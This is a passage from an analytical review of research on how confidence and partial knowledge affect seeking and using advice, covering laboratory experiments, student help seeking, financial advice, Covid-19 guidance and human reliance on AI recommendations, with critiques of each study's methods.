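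The average weight given to advice may describe hardly anyone's behavior. In Yaniv's experiment, participants gave the advice a weight of about 0.3 or less in 58% of their final estimates, 0.7 or more in 22%, and something in between in only 20%.

Bailey and colleagues didn't analyse the judges' expertise, so their figures can't show whether people with partial knowledge take less advice than beginners. Fewer than 5% of the experiments let people choose whether to get advice, so we can learn a lot from them about how people discount advice they receive, but very little about people who never seek it.

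### Better-informed judges

Yaniv compared judges by knowledge, but only by splitting the students into a more accurate half and a less accurate half. The more accurate half gave the advice a weight of 0.20, and the less accurate half gave it a weight of 0.33.

The more accurate students should have given advice less weight than the less accurate ones, and the formula for the best weight gives a rough idea of how far each half fell short of it. The average error was about 46 years in the more accurate half, 66 in the less accurate half and 50 among the advisers. If errors were independent and similarly spread, the best weight on advice was about 0.47 for the more accurate half and 0.64 for the less accurate half. (Yaniv's figure of 0.44 is lower because he averaged the best weights for single answers.) The more accurate half fell short of its best weight by 0.27 and the less accurate half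 by 0.31, so there is no sign here that knowing more made people neglect advice more.

But Yaniv sorted the students by the same 15 answers, so some of the more accurate half were only lucky. Suppose luck explained enough of the difference between the halves that the best weights on advice were really 0.52 for the better-informed students and 0.60 for the others. The shortfalls would then be 0.32 and 0.27, and the better-informed students would be using advice less well.

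A second experiment, with 48 students, shows more clearly how the two halves differed. This time the computer chose advice that was close to the student's own estimate, further from it or very far from it.

| Weight on advice | Near (about 24 years) | Intermediate (about 50) | Far (about 94) |
|---|---|---|---|
| More accurate half | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| Less accurate half | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.49 |

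The better-informed students dismissed advice most when it disagreed with them most, while the others used it about equally however far it was from their own estimates. Dismissing it was often sensible, because the adviser was only another student, and a guess 94 years away from a good estimate is probably wrong. When the adviser is an expert, a large disagreement is more likely to mean that the person being advised is wrong. People with a little knowledge who treated experts the same way would ignore expert advice when they most needed correcting. Yaniv's advisers were never experts, so this is a guess.

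### Raising and lowering confidence

Confident people take less advice. Bailey and colleagues cite a 2017 review by Rader and colleagues for this, but the judges' average confidence was not a significant predictor in the Bailey group's own comparison of experiments. One reason to be careful with the correlation is that confident people are often right, and then they have less use for advice.

In *The Detrimental Effects of Power on Confidence, Advice Taking, and Accuracy*, See, Morrison and colleagues (2011) surveyed professionals whose co-workers rated how readily they took advice, and ran experiments in which they made some people feel more powerful than others. Powerful people took less advice, and their greater confidence statistically accounted for at least some of the difference. In the last experiment, their answers were also less accurate. However, feeling powerful can change other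 things, such as how much people want to be seen deciding for themselves.

Desender, Boldt and Yeung (2018), in *Subjective Confidence Predicts Information Seeking in Decision Making*, changed confidence more directly. People judged the average colour of a group of shapes. The task can be hard because the average is close to the boundary between two colours, or because the shapes vary a lot around an average that is further from it. Desender and colleagues adjusted the displays until people were right equally often on both kinds, but people were less confident about the varied displays.

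They then let people ask for more information before answering. People asked more often when the shapes varied, though they were no more likely to be wrong. If people are right 75% of the time on both kinds of display, a further look is equally useful for both, and someone who judged their own accuracy perfectly would ask equally often. Something other than a greater need for help must therefore explain the extra requests.

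This is good evidence that confidence causes people to seek information, because the researchers decided which display each person saw, and accuracy was the same across displays. It isn't complete proof, because shapes of many colours might make people want another look for reasons other than confidence, such as feeling that they have missed some.

Nick Yeung's group has also used a task in which people say which of two briefly shown boxes contains more dots. According to *General method*, a chapter of a thesis on advice, the computer can keep changing the difficulty until everyone reaches the same accuracy, so that confident and hesitant people have the same need for advice. Pescetelli, Hauperich and Yeung (2021) used a task of this kind in *Confidence, advice seeking and changes of mind in decision making* and found that people sought advice when their confidence was low, much as a sensible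 decision-maker would. They were less sensible about using it, and many tended either to ignore it or to accept it outright instead of adjusting their confidence in proportion to its quality. People differed greatly in which they did.

These experiments support the claim that confidence controls the use of advice, at least over a few seconds. They can't test the effects of partial knowledge, because nobody has expert knowledge about dots. They also don't imply that the most overconfident people ask for the least advice, since an overconfident beginner can still be less confident than an expert.

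### Failing to explain trade with China

Another way to lower people's confidence is to have them explain something they think they understand. Most people believe they know how a toilet or a zip works until they have to describe it step by step. Psychologists call this mistaken belief the *illusion of explanatory depth*. In *Inducing feelings of ignorance makes people more receptive to expert (economist) opinion*, Meyers, Turpin and colleagues (2020) tested in five online studies whether asking Americans for such explanations makes them listen to economists.

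In the first study, 204 people rated statements such as "Trade with China makes most Americans better off" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They then saw how 100 people had answered and rated the statements again. Half the participants read that the 100 were professional economists and half that they were members of the public, though the figures were the same. Participants moved towards the majority, but not significantly further when the 100 were described as economists.

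In the second study, 399 people first wrote an explanation of how trade with China affects the American economy. Those who then saw the economists' views moved by 0.33 points on average, and those who saw the public's views moved by 0.11. In the third study, explaining how a city recycles its rubbish worked as well as explaining trade. In the fourth, which covered five economic issues, explaining how a helicopter takes off worked just as well. Meyers and colleagues concluded that failing to explain one thing makes people feel ignorant in general.

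None of these three studies had a group that did no explaining. The fourth was supposed to have one, made up of people who wrote about why they held their opinion, but they wrote much the same things as those who had to explain how the issue worked. The fifth study had a proper comparison, in which people copied out a passage of text instead:

| Average move towards the majority | Economists | Public |
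|---|---|---|
| Copied a text | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Wrote an explanation | 0.32 | 0.15 |

The explanation made no significant difference. Meyers and colleagues treat this as a failure of the writing task and base their conclusion on the pooled data from all five studies. In those data, people who hadn't written an explanation moved about equally far for economists (0.20) and the public (0.21), while people who had written one moved further for economists (0.30) than for the public (0.12).

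This comparison is weaker than it looks, because most people who wrote explanations were in studies that had no comparison group. Differences between the studies, such as the issues they covered, could account for some of the result. The pooled total of 2,862 people also seems to count those in the first study twice, once for each statement they rated, since Meyers's thesis version of the article gives 2,650. In an interview, *Exposing gaps in knowledge makes people more receptive to expert opinion* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2021), Meyers mentioned three further studies in which the effect appeared whatever people had to explain, but the study with the best comparison group found no effect.

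If the pooled result is right, feeling ignorant didn't make people more open to advice overall. They moved about 0.2 points on average with or without the explanation. With the explanation, they moved further towards economists and less far towards everyone else, so they became better at telling the two apart.

In other experiments, people prefer experts without such prompting. In *Advice-taking in carbon footprint assessments* (Sancar, Nera and colleagues, 2025), 550 people in the Netherlands and Türkiye estimated the carbon footprint of a flight, and they gave more weight to an expert's estimate than to another participant's. People may be more willing to accept that an expert knows better when the question is a number rather than whether a policy is good for the country. The expert's advantage was smaller among people who scored high on *epistemic individualism*, the view that people should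 work out the truth for themselves. People can hold that view however much they know, so someone who ignores experts isn't necessarily overrating their own knowledge.

### The expert and the populist

Meyers and colleagues told people which advisers were economists, whereas Alysandratos, Boukouras and colleagues (2023), in *'Identify the Expert'*, left people to work it out. They gave 600 people in England and Wales ten economics questions, each with two possible answers. Two computerized advisers, labelled J and M, answered the same questions. The Expert always gave the answer that most academic economists accept. The Populist always gave the most popular answer in a survey of 120 members of the public, which was right on four of the ten questions. Participants knew all this but not which adviser was which. They then chose one adviser to answer the questions for them, and earned £3.15 if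 they chose the Expert and £1.05 if they chose the Populist.

In the experiment, 32.5% of participants chose the Expert, less than the 50% expected if they had chosen at random. Most chose the adviser who agreed with them more often, which works well for people who know the subject but badly for those who share the public's mistakes. Fewer than 30% answered the hardest question correctly, but average confidence on it was above 80%.

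A second group of 200 also learned how many questions they had got right, which is enough to identify the Expert in most cases. Suppose someone got four right, and agreed with J on eight questions and with M on four. The Expert is always right, so the Expert must agree with them on exactly four questions, and is therefore M. Of the 200, 42% chose the Expert, which is better than 32.5% but still worse than chance.

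Alysandratos and colleagues take the improvement as evidence that overconfidence explains part of the problem. However, the score both showed people how little they knew and gave them a way to work out who the Expert was. A third group had to pick the Expert using the same information about a stranger's answers, which did not correct their view of themselves. The most important cases are those in which the answers shown agreed more often with the Populist's than with the Expert's. In these cases, 17% of people chose the Expert with no score, 39% with their own score and 33% with a stranger's. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from the extra clue rather than from a drop in overconfidence.

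Other results also suggest that confidence mattered less than one might expect. Among people who faced these harder cases, average confidence in their answers didn't predict which adviser they chose. In the full statistical model of all 600 participants, those who described themselves as less knowledgeable about economic policy were, if anything, slightly less likely to choose the Expert.

People who knew more were much more likely to choose the Expert. With few exceptions, 10% to 50% of people chose the Expert at each score below six, compared with 80% to 100% at scores of eight or more. The share did not dip at middle scores, but a middle score here doesn't indicate partial knowledge. Someone who guesses every answer will get about five right, while people who score two or three usually hold popular but mistaken views. They are in the same position as the man in the earlier example who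 rated advisers by how often they agreed with him.

### The whole chain in one experiment

Almost none of these experiments includes a true intermediate group. Yaniv split students into two halves, Meyers and colleagues didn't sort people by knowledge of economics, and people can get a medium score on ten two-option questions just by guessing. The symptom-sheet experiments by Hong and colleagues come closest.

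The students diagnosed invented patients, choosing among four illnesses for each. Three physicians had checked the cases, and Hong and colleagues kept those that people in a trial run had diagnosed correctly 40% to 60% of the time. Each patient's symptoms came in three parts, and after each part the students chose a diagnosis and rated their confidence from 25% (a pure guess) to 100%. In the first experiment, everyone saw all three parts for six patients. In the second, with six new patients, they could stop after the first or second part.

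| | No information | Five minutes with the sheet | Kept the sheet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of students | 30 | 27 | 29 |
| Experiment 1: bias index after first instalment | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| after second | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| after third | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Experiment 2: bias index after first instalment | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.12 |
| Asked for the second instalment | 60% | 42% | 60% |
| Asked for the third | 45% | 33% | 61% |

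In the second experiment, accuracy hardly differed between the groups. The least confident group, which kept the sheet, asked for advice most and the most confident group asked least, as expected from the experiments with colours and dots.

The groups are harder to place on a scale of knowledge. In the first experiment, the students who kept the sheet were about 11 points less confident than those who had never seen one, but no more accurate. The "intermediate" students performed worst, so the result looks as much like the Dunning–Kruger effect as like a peak at intermediate knowledge. Keeping the sheet also differs from expertise because a student who can look up measles before answering can see which other illnesses fit, whereas an expert has to remember them. Looking things up is a way of seeking information, so the group that asked for the most symptoms may also have been looking things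 up the most.

Hong and colleagues also appear to have treated repeated answers from the same student as independent, which makes results look more certain than they are. *Degrees of freedom* measure roughly how many independent observations a test rests on. A comparison of three groups with 86 students in all should have about 83, but Hong and colleagues report about 248 for accuracy and overconfidence, close to the 258 that come from counting each student once per instalment. Their test of requests has about 144, close to two choices for each of 74 students. Three answers from one person are less informative than one answer from each of three people.

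A simpler test counts each student once, using the published averages and spreads. The gap in requests at the first choice between the five-minute group and the group with no information, 42% against 60%, holds up well. If the sheet had made no difference, a gap that large would appear about once in 300 experiments. The evidence on overconfidence is weaker than Hong and colleagues' figures suggest. After the third instalment of the first experiment, a gap as large as the one between 0.37 and 0.23 would appear by chance about once in 20 experiments.

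The table of requests covers only 74 of the 86 students, and Hong and colleagues don't explain why. The other 12 may never have asked for anything, and so never faced a second choice. Counting them as zeros would lower the first-choice rates to about 54%, 36% and 50%, and the five-minute group would still have the lowest rate.

The second experiment is also not an independent repeat of the first, because the same students did both in one session and stayed in the same groups. If chance had put a few unusually confident people in the five-minute group, they would have raised its confidence, and probably lowered its requests for advice, both times. Hong and colleagues registered their hypotheses and analysis plan only after collecting and analysing the data, as they disclose. Registering beforehand would have ruled out choosing the analysis that gave the clearest result. They also compare only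 group averages. If overconfidence stops people from asking for advice, the more overconfident students within each group should have asked for less, but Hong and colleagues report no test of this.

The most important limit of these experiments is that students could ask only for more symptoms. In the first experiment, where everyone saw every symptom, accuracy did not improve significantly from one instalment to the next, so students who stopped early in the second experiment gave up little. Partly informed people asked for less, but these experiments don't show that they asked for too little. Another experiment could offer a doctor's diagnosis at a small price instead of another symptom. The five-minute group would then have something worth asking for, and the researchers could measure how much students lost each time they refused it.

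## Who asks for advice in everyday life

The students in Hong and colleagues' study could ask only for another symptom. Outside the laboratory, people decide whether to see a tutor, a financial adviser or a doctor, and researchers have studied who does. If the simplest version of the claim about partial knowledge is right, people in the middle should ask for advice less than both beginners and experts. A study needs at least three levels of knowledge to test this, but most studies of advice seeking compare two levels or fit a straight line.

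### Students who need help

Students with a moderate need for help seem to ask for it most. *The Relationship of Help-Seeking Inclinations to Traditional Predictors of Academic Success* (Roszkowski, 2013) reports that the education researchers Karabenick and Knapp proposed in 1988 that help seeking follows an inverted U, with outstanding and failing students asking least. *Attachment and Goal Orientation as Predictors of University Students' Academic Help-Seeking Intentions* (Flynn-Dastoor, 2006) reports from the same work that students who most needed help were as unlikely to seek it as those who least needed it.

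This is the reverse of a dip, and it is the clearest evidence against the simple form of the claim. But the scale, which runs from little to great need and which Roszkowski also describes in terms of grades, covers only university students. Someone failing second-year chemistry still knows more chemistry than most people, so the whole curve may lie within what other studies would call partial knowledge.

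Outstanding students may rarely ask for help because they need little. Roszkowski suggests that failing students may not ask because they can't tell how much help they need, because they have given up, or because asking would confirm their sense of being inadequate. Only the first reason involves misjudging one's own knowledge, since the other two would keep people from asking even if they judged it perfectly.

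Many people don't ask for help when they need it. Flynn-Dastoor cites another 1988 study by Knapp and Karabenick, in which 94% of the students surveyed at a large American university said they had needed help with courses or study skills in the previous term. Of those, 24% had asked nobody, not even a friend.

Roszkowski's own survey hints at overconfidence among students with high admissions-test scores but a low class rank. Before their first term at a private American university, 687 students answered the question "When you experience problems, what are you most likely to do?" on a scale from 1 ("work it out myself") to 10 ("seek counseling"). About 78% chose 5 or lower. For about 350 of them, Roszkowski also had scores on the SAT, a standard admissions test, and their rank in their high-school class. Students with a good class rank were more inclined to ask for help, while students with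 high SAT scores were less inclined. Those with high SAT scores and a low class rank were the least inclined, averaging 2.80, compared with 4.13 for students with the opposite profile.

Students who test well but did poorly at school have some reason to think they are able, and they probably missed much of the material. They might be the overconfident, partly informed people the claim describes. But the survey didn't ask how much they thought they knew, and they may have done poorly at school because they never asked for help. SAT scores and class rank together explained only about 5% of the variation in answers.

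Roszkowski then compared the answers with first-term grades, on a scale up to 4. The average grade was 2.82 among students who chose 1, rose to 3.17 among those who chose 7, and fell to 2.61 among those who chose 10. Roszkowski takes this as confirming Karabenick and Knapp's curve, but in their curve the best students ask little, while in Roszkowski's the best grades went to students who were fairly willing to ask. Both can be true, since a good student may be willing to ask but seldom need to. The fall at the top of the scale also rests on fewer than 20 students, the roughly 2% who chose 10.

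Counts of help requests also combine two kinds of request. Education researchers call help *instrumental* when a student wants just enough to work out the rest, and *executive* when the student wants someone else to supply the answer. *Academic Help-Seeking and Achievement of Postsecondary Students* (Fong, Gonzales and Hill-Troglin Cox, 2023) combined 108 studies and found only a very small positive link between help seeking and achievement overall. Instrumental requests were associated with higher achievement, and executive requests with lower. If weak students mostly ask for answers to copy, a high number of requests doesn't mean they are using advice well.

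People also ask for advice for reasons that have little to do with how much they know. Flynn-Dastoor gave 201 Canadian undergraduates hypothetical academic problems and asked how likely they were to seek help. Among the traits the study measured, the best predictors were seeing other people as available and caring, and wanting to master the material.

### Hints from a tutoring program

Computer tutors record every step a student takes, so researchers don't have to rely on self-reports. In *Help Avoidance*, Almeda, Baker and Corbett analysed the logs of Carnegie Mellon University undergraduates using a genetics tutor, 72 in one module and 52 in another. At any step in a problem, students could try an answer or ask for a hint.

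The program uses Bayesian Knowledge Tracing to estimate the chance that a student knows each skill. Suppose the estimate is 50%, a student who knows the skill slips up 10% of the time, and one who doesn't know it guesses right 20% of the time. A right answer raises the estimate to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10), or 82%. A wrong answer lowers it to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.40), or 11%. The program then raises the estimate a little to account for what the student may have learned from the step.

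Almeda and colleagues looked at all the steps on which a student's estimated knowledge was below a cut-off, such as 60%. They measured help avoidance as the share of those steps on which the student gave a wrong answer without first asking for a hint. They repeated this for every cut-off from almost 0% to 100%. The share gradually fell in both modules as the cut-off rose. If students with intermediate knowledge had avoided help most on this measure, the share should have risen as the cut-off began to include them.

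The measure makes a dip hard to see, however, because it counts only wrong answers, and students who know more make fewer of them. Here is an invented example:

| Out of 100 steps | Asks first | Tries alone | Gets wrong | Help avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows little | 40 | 60 | 45 | 45% |
| Knows about half | 10 | 90 | 36 | 36% |

The second student asks a quarter as often as the first, and still has the lower rate of help avoidance.

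The estimates of students' knowledge can also be wrong, because the program treats a request for a hint as a mistake. When a student who half knows a skill sensibly asks for a hint, the estimate drops from 50% to 11%, and the logs then show a request from a student who knows little. Students can also see a bar that displays their estimated skill, and some avoid hints so that the bar won't fall.

Students who avoided help more also did worse on later tests of whether they could remember the material, apply it to new problems and build on it. The correlations were negative at nearly every cut-off. At 15%, for example, they ranged from −0.43 to −0.57 in one module and from −0.18 to −0.25 in the other. These correlations don't prove that asking would have helped, because help avoidance includes getting the step wrong, and students who make more mistakes in the program will probably make more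 on the tests. Almeda and colleagues mention earlier work by Roll and colleagues in which extra coaching got students to ask for hints more appropriately but didn't improve what they learned.

The link with later results was fairly consistent for the first problem on a skill, and close to zero or positive by the last. The link differed across the two modules for the problems in between, where a beginner's bubble would appear.

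Earlier tutoring studies mostly compare students with high and low prior knowledge. Wood and Wood found in 1999 that students with more knowledge were more likely to ask for help after a mistake. Puustinen found in 1998 that students with little knowledge often didn't ask when they needed to, and that when they did, they wanted to know whether their answer was right, not how to solve the problem. When Wood later adjusted the difficulty of the problems to each student's knowledge, the two groups used help equally well. The weaker students may have been too busy with hard problems to notice that they needed help. None of these comparisons has a middle group, but their results fit Karabenick and Knapp's finding that the weakest students neglect help most.

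### Shoppers

Research on shopping gives a reason to expect that people with moderate knowledge ask for advice the most. A fact about a product is worth looking up only if it is new to the shopper and the shopper can understand it. Suppose a shopper who knows a tenth of the facts about cameras can understand a tenth of the rest, one who knows half can understand half of the rest, and so on. Then 9% of the facts are worth looking up for the first shopper (0.1 × 0.9), 25% for the second, and 9% again for one who knows nine tenths.

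Two classic studies found peaks of this kind. In 1980, Bettman and Park had consumers think aloud while they chose a product, and those with moderate knowledge and experience made more use of the available information than those with little or a lot. In 1984, Johnson and Russo gave people information about cars and tested what they learned. People who were moderately familiar with cars learned most when they had to choose one car, but learning rose with familiarity when they had to rate every car. One explanation is that knowledgeable buyers who only have to choose can quickly rule out most of the cars and ignore the details. If so, the peak reflects experts' skill in ignoring information as much as any eagerness for it among people with moderate knowledge.

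Both studies included a middle group, which makes them more relevant than most. But reading about a product isn't the same as asking someone for advice. People who know a little may read a lot because they want to decide without a salesperson or an expert.

In a 1983 study described by Sprenger (2016) in *Financial Literacy*, Biehal found that shoppers with above-average knowledge of a product still searched heavily for information if they felt ignorant, while those with below-average knowledge who felt sure of themselves relied on what they already knew. Sprenger also cites findings that overconfident entrepreneurs and venture capitalists searched for less information. These results support the claim that confidence governs how much people search, but they don't show who is most overconfident.

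### Financial advisers

Studies of financial advice seem to contradict each other, partly because some measure knowledge with a short test and others ask people to rate their own knowledge.

People who rate their own knowledge highly tend to use advisers less. In the research Sprenger reviews, Hackethal and colleagues found that German retail investors who thought they knew less relied more on advice. Kramer found in 2012 that bank clients who saw themselves as less financially literate were more likely to ask for expert help. Finke and colleagues found that people who rated their knowledge highly were less likely to pay for professional advice.

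People who score higher on tests of financial knowledge, by contrast, often use advice more. Using a 2009 American survey, Collins found that people with higher financial literacy, income or education used advice more. Bucher-Koenen and Koenen found the same for literacy in a German survey, and Lusardi and Mitchell found that people with high literacy consulted financial planners more often. Hung and Yoong, however, found that people with low literacy sought advice more often, whether literacy was tested or self-rated.

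If confidence makes people less likely to use an adviser and knowledge makes them more likely to, then the people most likely to go without one are those who know little and think they know a lot. This fits the claim that confidence governs the use of advice. But it doesn't imply that these people have an intermediate level of knowledge, and Sprenger mentions an explanation in which they know the least and can't recognise how little they know.

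Financial knowledge may not itself lead people to seek advice. People with more money usually have more to ask about, and may have learned about finance from an adviser. Bucher-Koenen and Koenen suggest that advisers also give better advice to clients who know more. In their data, people with high financial literacy asked for advice more often but were less likely to follow it.

A straight-line trend from low to high knowledge also can't show a dip in the middle. Suppose that 40% of people with low literacy consult an adviser, 20% of those in the middle and 30% of those with high literacy. A straight line fitted to these figures falls from 35% to 25%, so a researcher would report that knowledge slightly reduces the demand for advice and miss that the middle group asks least.

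### Buying advice in Bochum

Sprenger tested knowledge and confidence together in an experiment with 66 students at the Ruhr University in Bochum. The students rated their financial literacy from 0 to 5 and then took a five-question test. Anyone whose rating was higher than their score counted as overconfident. The students then made five financial decisions, such as choosing a bank account or a loan, and earned up to €3 for each.

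In one version, 37 students had a budget of €4 to spend on explanations of financial terms, at €0.20 each, or on recommendations from other students. A recommendation cost €0.40 if it came from a student who had rated their own literacy as very high, and €0.80 if it came from one who had answered all five test questions correctly. Sprenger calls the second kind expert advice.

The students bought advice only 27 times in 185 decisions, and those with better test scores bought less of it (a correlation of −0.35). Among students who got at least four questions right, only those who underrated themselves bought any. Students with high scores who bought advice waited about six and a half minutes on average, against just over three for the others. Among students with low scores, the overconfident bought an average of 1.00 pieces of advice, while those who judged themselves accurately bought 1.66,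 but the overall link between confidence and buying advice wasn't statistically significant.

In the other version, 29 students could buy only explanations. Students who underrated themselves bought at least one for 66% of their decisions, accurate students for 38%, and overconfident students for 20%. The comparison is weaker than it looks because it treats 145 decisions as independent when they came from 29 people, only seven of whom were overconfident. A self-rating of 4 also isn't a prediction of four right answers, and a student who got all five questions right couldn't count as overconfident, whatever rating they gave themselves.

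Students with high scores bought less advice than the others in the first version but more explanations in the second, 5.3 on average against 2.4. An explanation helps people who know enough to use it, while a recommendation replaces their own thinking. Explanations may therefore complement knowledge and recommendations substitute for it. Whether people with some knowledge seek advice may then depend on which of the two a study offers.

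Not buying advice could be sensible. A student who expected to earn €2.40 from a decision could gain at most €0.60 from advice that cost €0.80. The advice also wasn't always good. On one decision, the expert recommended borrowing on a credit card, which met only some of the stated criteria.

Students who bought advice followed it 26 times out of 27, regardless of their literacy or whether the advice was the best available. People discount advice much more in judge–adviser experiments, few of which let them choose whether to receive it. People who have paid for a recommendation have already decided they need one. If people outside the laboratory also follow the advice they choose to get, overconfident people neglect advice mainly by not asking for it, and studies that give everyone advice will miss most of this neglect.

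Sprenger compared students with high and low scores and calculated correlations, so the experiment had no middle group. Students who got three questions right counted as having low literacy, as did anyone who got none.

### Following Covid-19 guidance

Health guidance is advice that people receive without asking. *Navigating the COVID-19 infodemic* (Lisi, 2023) surveyed 1,689 people in Great Britain in April 2021, at the end of the third national lockdown. Participants judged whether 28 statements about Covid-19 and general science were true, rated their confidence in each answer, and answered questions about the lockdown and vaccination.

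Lisi measured resolution, which is how well people's confidence separated their right answers from their wrong ones, and corrected it for how much they knew. People who know more find it easier to tell right answers from wrong ones, so Lisi divided the information in each person's confidence ratings by the information in their true-or-false answers. A ratio of 1 means that their confidence made full use of what they knew. A ratio of 0.5 means that someone with half the knowledge could have given equally informative ratings.

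The average ratio was 0.98 for general science and 0.82 for Covid-19, although people answered the Covid-19 questions more accurately. Leaving out the 19% who believed that China had spread the virus deliberately as a weapon made almost no difference. Lisi attributes the gap to misinformation, which can make people doubt true claims and feel sure of false ones.

People with a higher ratio for Covid-19 were more willing to be vaccinated, more likely to report wearing masks and avoiding gatherings, and more supportive of closing schools and pubs. These links remained after Lisi controlled for knowledge, age, education, income and politics. They tended to be stronger for attitudes and vaccination than for reported behaviour.

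This is good evidence that how people judge their own knowledge matters separately from how much they know. It is only indirect evidence about overconfidence, because someone can be 20 points too sure of everything and still have a ratio of 1. The survey also can't show which came first, since people who disliked the lockdown may have become surer of false claims that justified breaking it. Lisi modelled the effect of knowledge as a straight line, so the results don't show whether people with middling knowledge followed the guidance less than others.

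People may also be reluctant to take advice regardless of how much they know. Grossmann and colleagues recently asked more than 3,500 adults in a dozen countries how they would make decisions, and most preferred to rely on their own judgement. If people at every level of knowledge prefer to decide for themselves, partial knowledge may not be the reason that partly informed people often don't ask for advice. To find out, researchers would need to compare them with everyone else.

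### Asking most often and still too little

A different version of the claim could still be true despite Karabenick and Knapp's finding. People in the middle might ask for help more often than others and still miss more of the help that would benefit them. Whether they do depends on how useful help is at each level.

Suppose that top students ask for help with one assignment a term, middling students with three and failing students with one. The table shows how much useful help each group misses under two assumptions about how many assignments they would do better on with help.

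| | Top | Middling | Failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for help | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Would benefit, if weaker students gain more | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| Misses | 0 | 1 | 7 |
| Would benefit, if the weakest can't use the help | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| Misses | 0 | 3 | 1 |

Under the first assumption, the middling students do fairly well at seeking help, and the failing students badly neglect it. Under the second, the middling students ask for help most often but also miss the most chances to ask. The same counts of requests are consistent with both assumptions.

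The first assumption is more plausible for students. Tutors and remedial courses exist for people who are struggling, and Almeda and colleagues cite studies in which students with little prior knowledge did better when they asked for help more often, while those with a lot did not. Karabenick and Knapp's finding is therefore evidence against this version of the claim too. The second assumption might hold where knowing more makes advice more useful, as it may in a legal dispute.

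Friedman's study of doctors came closer to measuring how often people miss out on useful advice, because it recorded whether the doctors would have asked about the cases they got wrong. On that measure, residents did no worse than faculty. A wrong diagnosis shows that the doctor needed help, but a colleague might not have known the right answer either. To measure whether advice would have helped, researchers could give it to a random half of the people who hadn't asked for it, at each level of knowledge, and see at which level results improved most.

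## Experiments with AI as the adviser

With an AI as the adviser, researchers can choose in advance how often the advice is right, and so measure under-reliance and over-reliance directly.

Suppose someone disagrees with an AI on ten questions, and the AI is right on six of them and the person on four. If the person switches to the AI's answer on three of the six and one of the four, they reject half of the good advice (50% under-reliance) and accept a quarter of the bad (25% over-reliance). Neither rate can be worked out from the overall switch rate of 40%.

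### Knowing a little about AI

Knowing about an adviser is different from knowing about the subject. Someone may understand how AI systems go wrong and know nothing about medicine, or the reverse. Horowitz and Kahn (2023) studied knowledge of the adviser in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, predicting that people who knew least about AI would avoid its advice, those who knew a little would rely on it too much, and those who knew most would rely on it about the right amount.

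A survey experiment included 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's. In most rounds they then saw a recommendation from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer.

Horowitz and Kahn scored each person's background in AI using two quiz questions, how much they had heard or read about AI, and their experience with programming and AI applications. The quiz measured knowledge, and the other two parts measured exposure. The table shows how likely people were to change their answers after AI advice, according to the fitted curves.

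| Part of the score | Lowest score | Peak | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Having heard about AI | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

This study has a genuine middle group, which used AI advice the most. The claim about partial knowledge predicts the opposite for people who know a little about a subject.

The rise is better established than the fall. Only 25 people got both quiz questions right, so there were hardly any experts. The combined figure of 16% is a prediction for a score of 1, but nobody scored above about 0.9, where the published formula gives roughly 19%. The formula also puts the peak at about 0.42, higher than three quarters of participants scored, although the unadjusted averages peaked near the average score of 0.22.

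The middle group probably over-relied on the AI, but a count of changed answers can't prove it. The recommendations were right only about half the time, no better than chance, so nobody had much to gain from following them. Most people had little to lose either, since they averaged only 53% in the practice rounds. The best evidence that knowing about AI helped comes from people who did badly in practice. Of their switches that changed the result, about 50% corrected a mistake among those who knew least about AI, compared with nearly 70% among those who knew most.

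The practice rounds also give a rough measure of skill at the task itself. People who got none of the five right later changed their answers after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those who got all five. Participants saw their practice results, so those who did well had good reason to trust their own judgment. Horowitz and Kahn describe a general decline in switching as practice scores rose, rather than a dip at middling scores.

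Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 university-educated people of similar age from the earlier survey. When the AI was wrong on the easier rounds, the cadets followed it about 8% of the time and the others 18%, after adjustment for other differences. The cadets had more background in AI, but they were also better at recognising aircraft, getting 77% right when practising compared with 52%. Neither difference predicted who followed wrong advice in the statistical model. However, the model fitted only a straight line for AI background, so it could have missed a peak among people with a moderate amount.

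Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds. This figure probably overstates under-reliance, because the analysis seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the person's first answer. It covers 1,592 rounds, close to the total of about 1,560 expected if 702 people each had five easy rounds with a four-in-nine chance of AI advice in each.

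### Overestimating a logic score

*Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) is an early test of whether overconfident people neglect AI advice. In the study, 249 people answered two sets of six logic questions, each with four possible answers. In one question, a doctor argues that a country has few ulcers because its doctors prescribe little ulcer medicine, and the participant chooses the fact that would most strengthen the argument. Participants answered each question alone, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own. The AI was right on four questions in each set. After each set, participants estimated how many they had got right.

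The table shows the results for the first set.

| | Underestimated their score | Estimated it correctly | Overestimated it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right after seeing the advice | 72% | 61% | 45% |
| Switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing | 50% | 53% | 32% |
| Took the AI's answer when it was right and they were wrong | 65% | 58% | 27% |
| Kept their own answer when it was right and the AI was wrong | 67% | 41% | 27% |

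The 101 people who overestimated their scores switched to the AI's answer less often and passed up far more good advice. He et al. conclude that overestimation leads to under-reliance.

But they measured overestimation by comparing each person's estimate with the score *after* the advice, which could produce much of this result. Suppose two people each get two questions right alone, and both guess that they finished with four. One accepts two correct suggestions from the AI and does finish with four. The other rejects them and finishes with two. Only the second person counts as overestimating, because that person rejected the advice. A fairer test would have people estimate their scores before they saw any advice.

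The last row of the table shows that when the overestimators were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer only 27% of the time. This also doesn't fit the idea that overconfident people simply trust themselves too much. They were bad at judging both when to take the AI's advice and when to reject it.

He and colleagues compared the highest-scoring quarter of participants with the lowest-scoring quarter. They didn't report the middle half separately, but its figures can be roughly estimated from their totals. In the bottom quarter, 46 of 63 people overestimated their scores (73%), and in the top quarter, 7 of 63 did (11%). That leaves 48 of the 123 people in between (39%). Overestimation became less common as scores rose, with no peak in the middle, though low scorers have more room to overestimate.

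### A tutorial with mixed results

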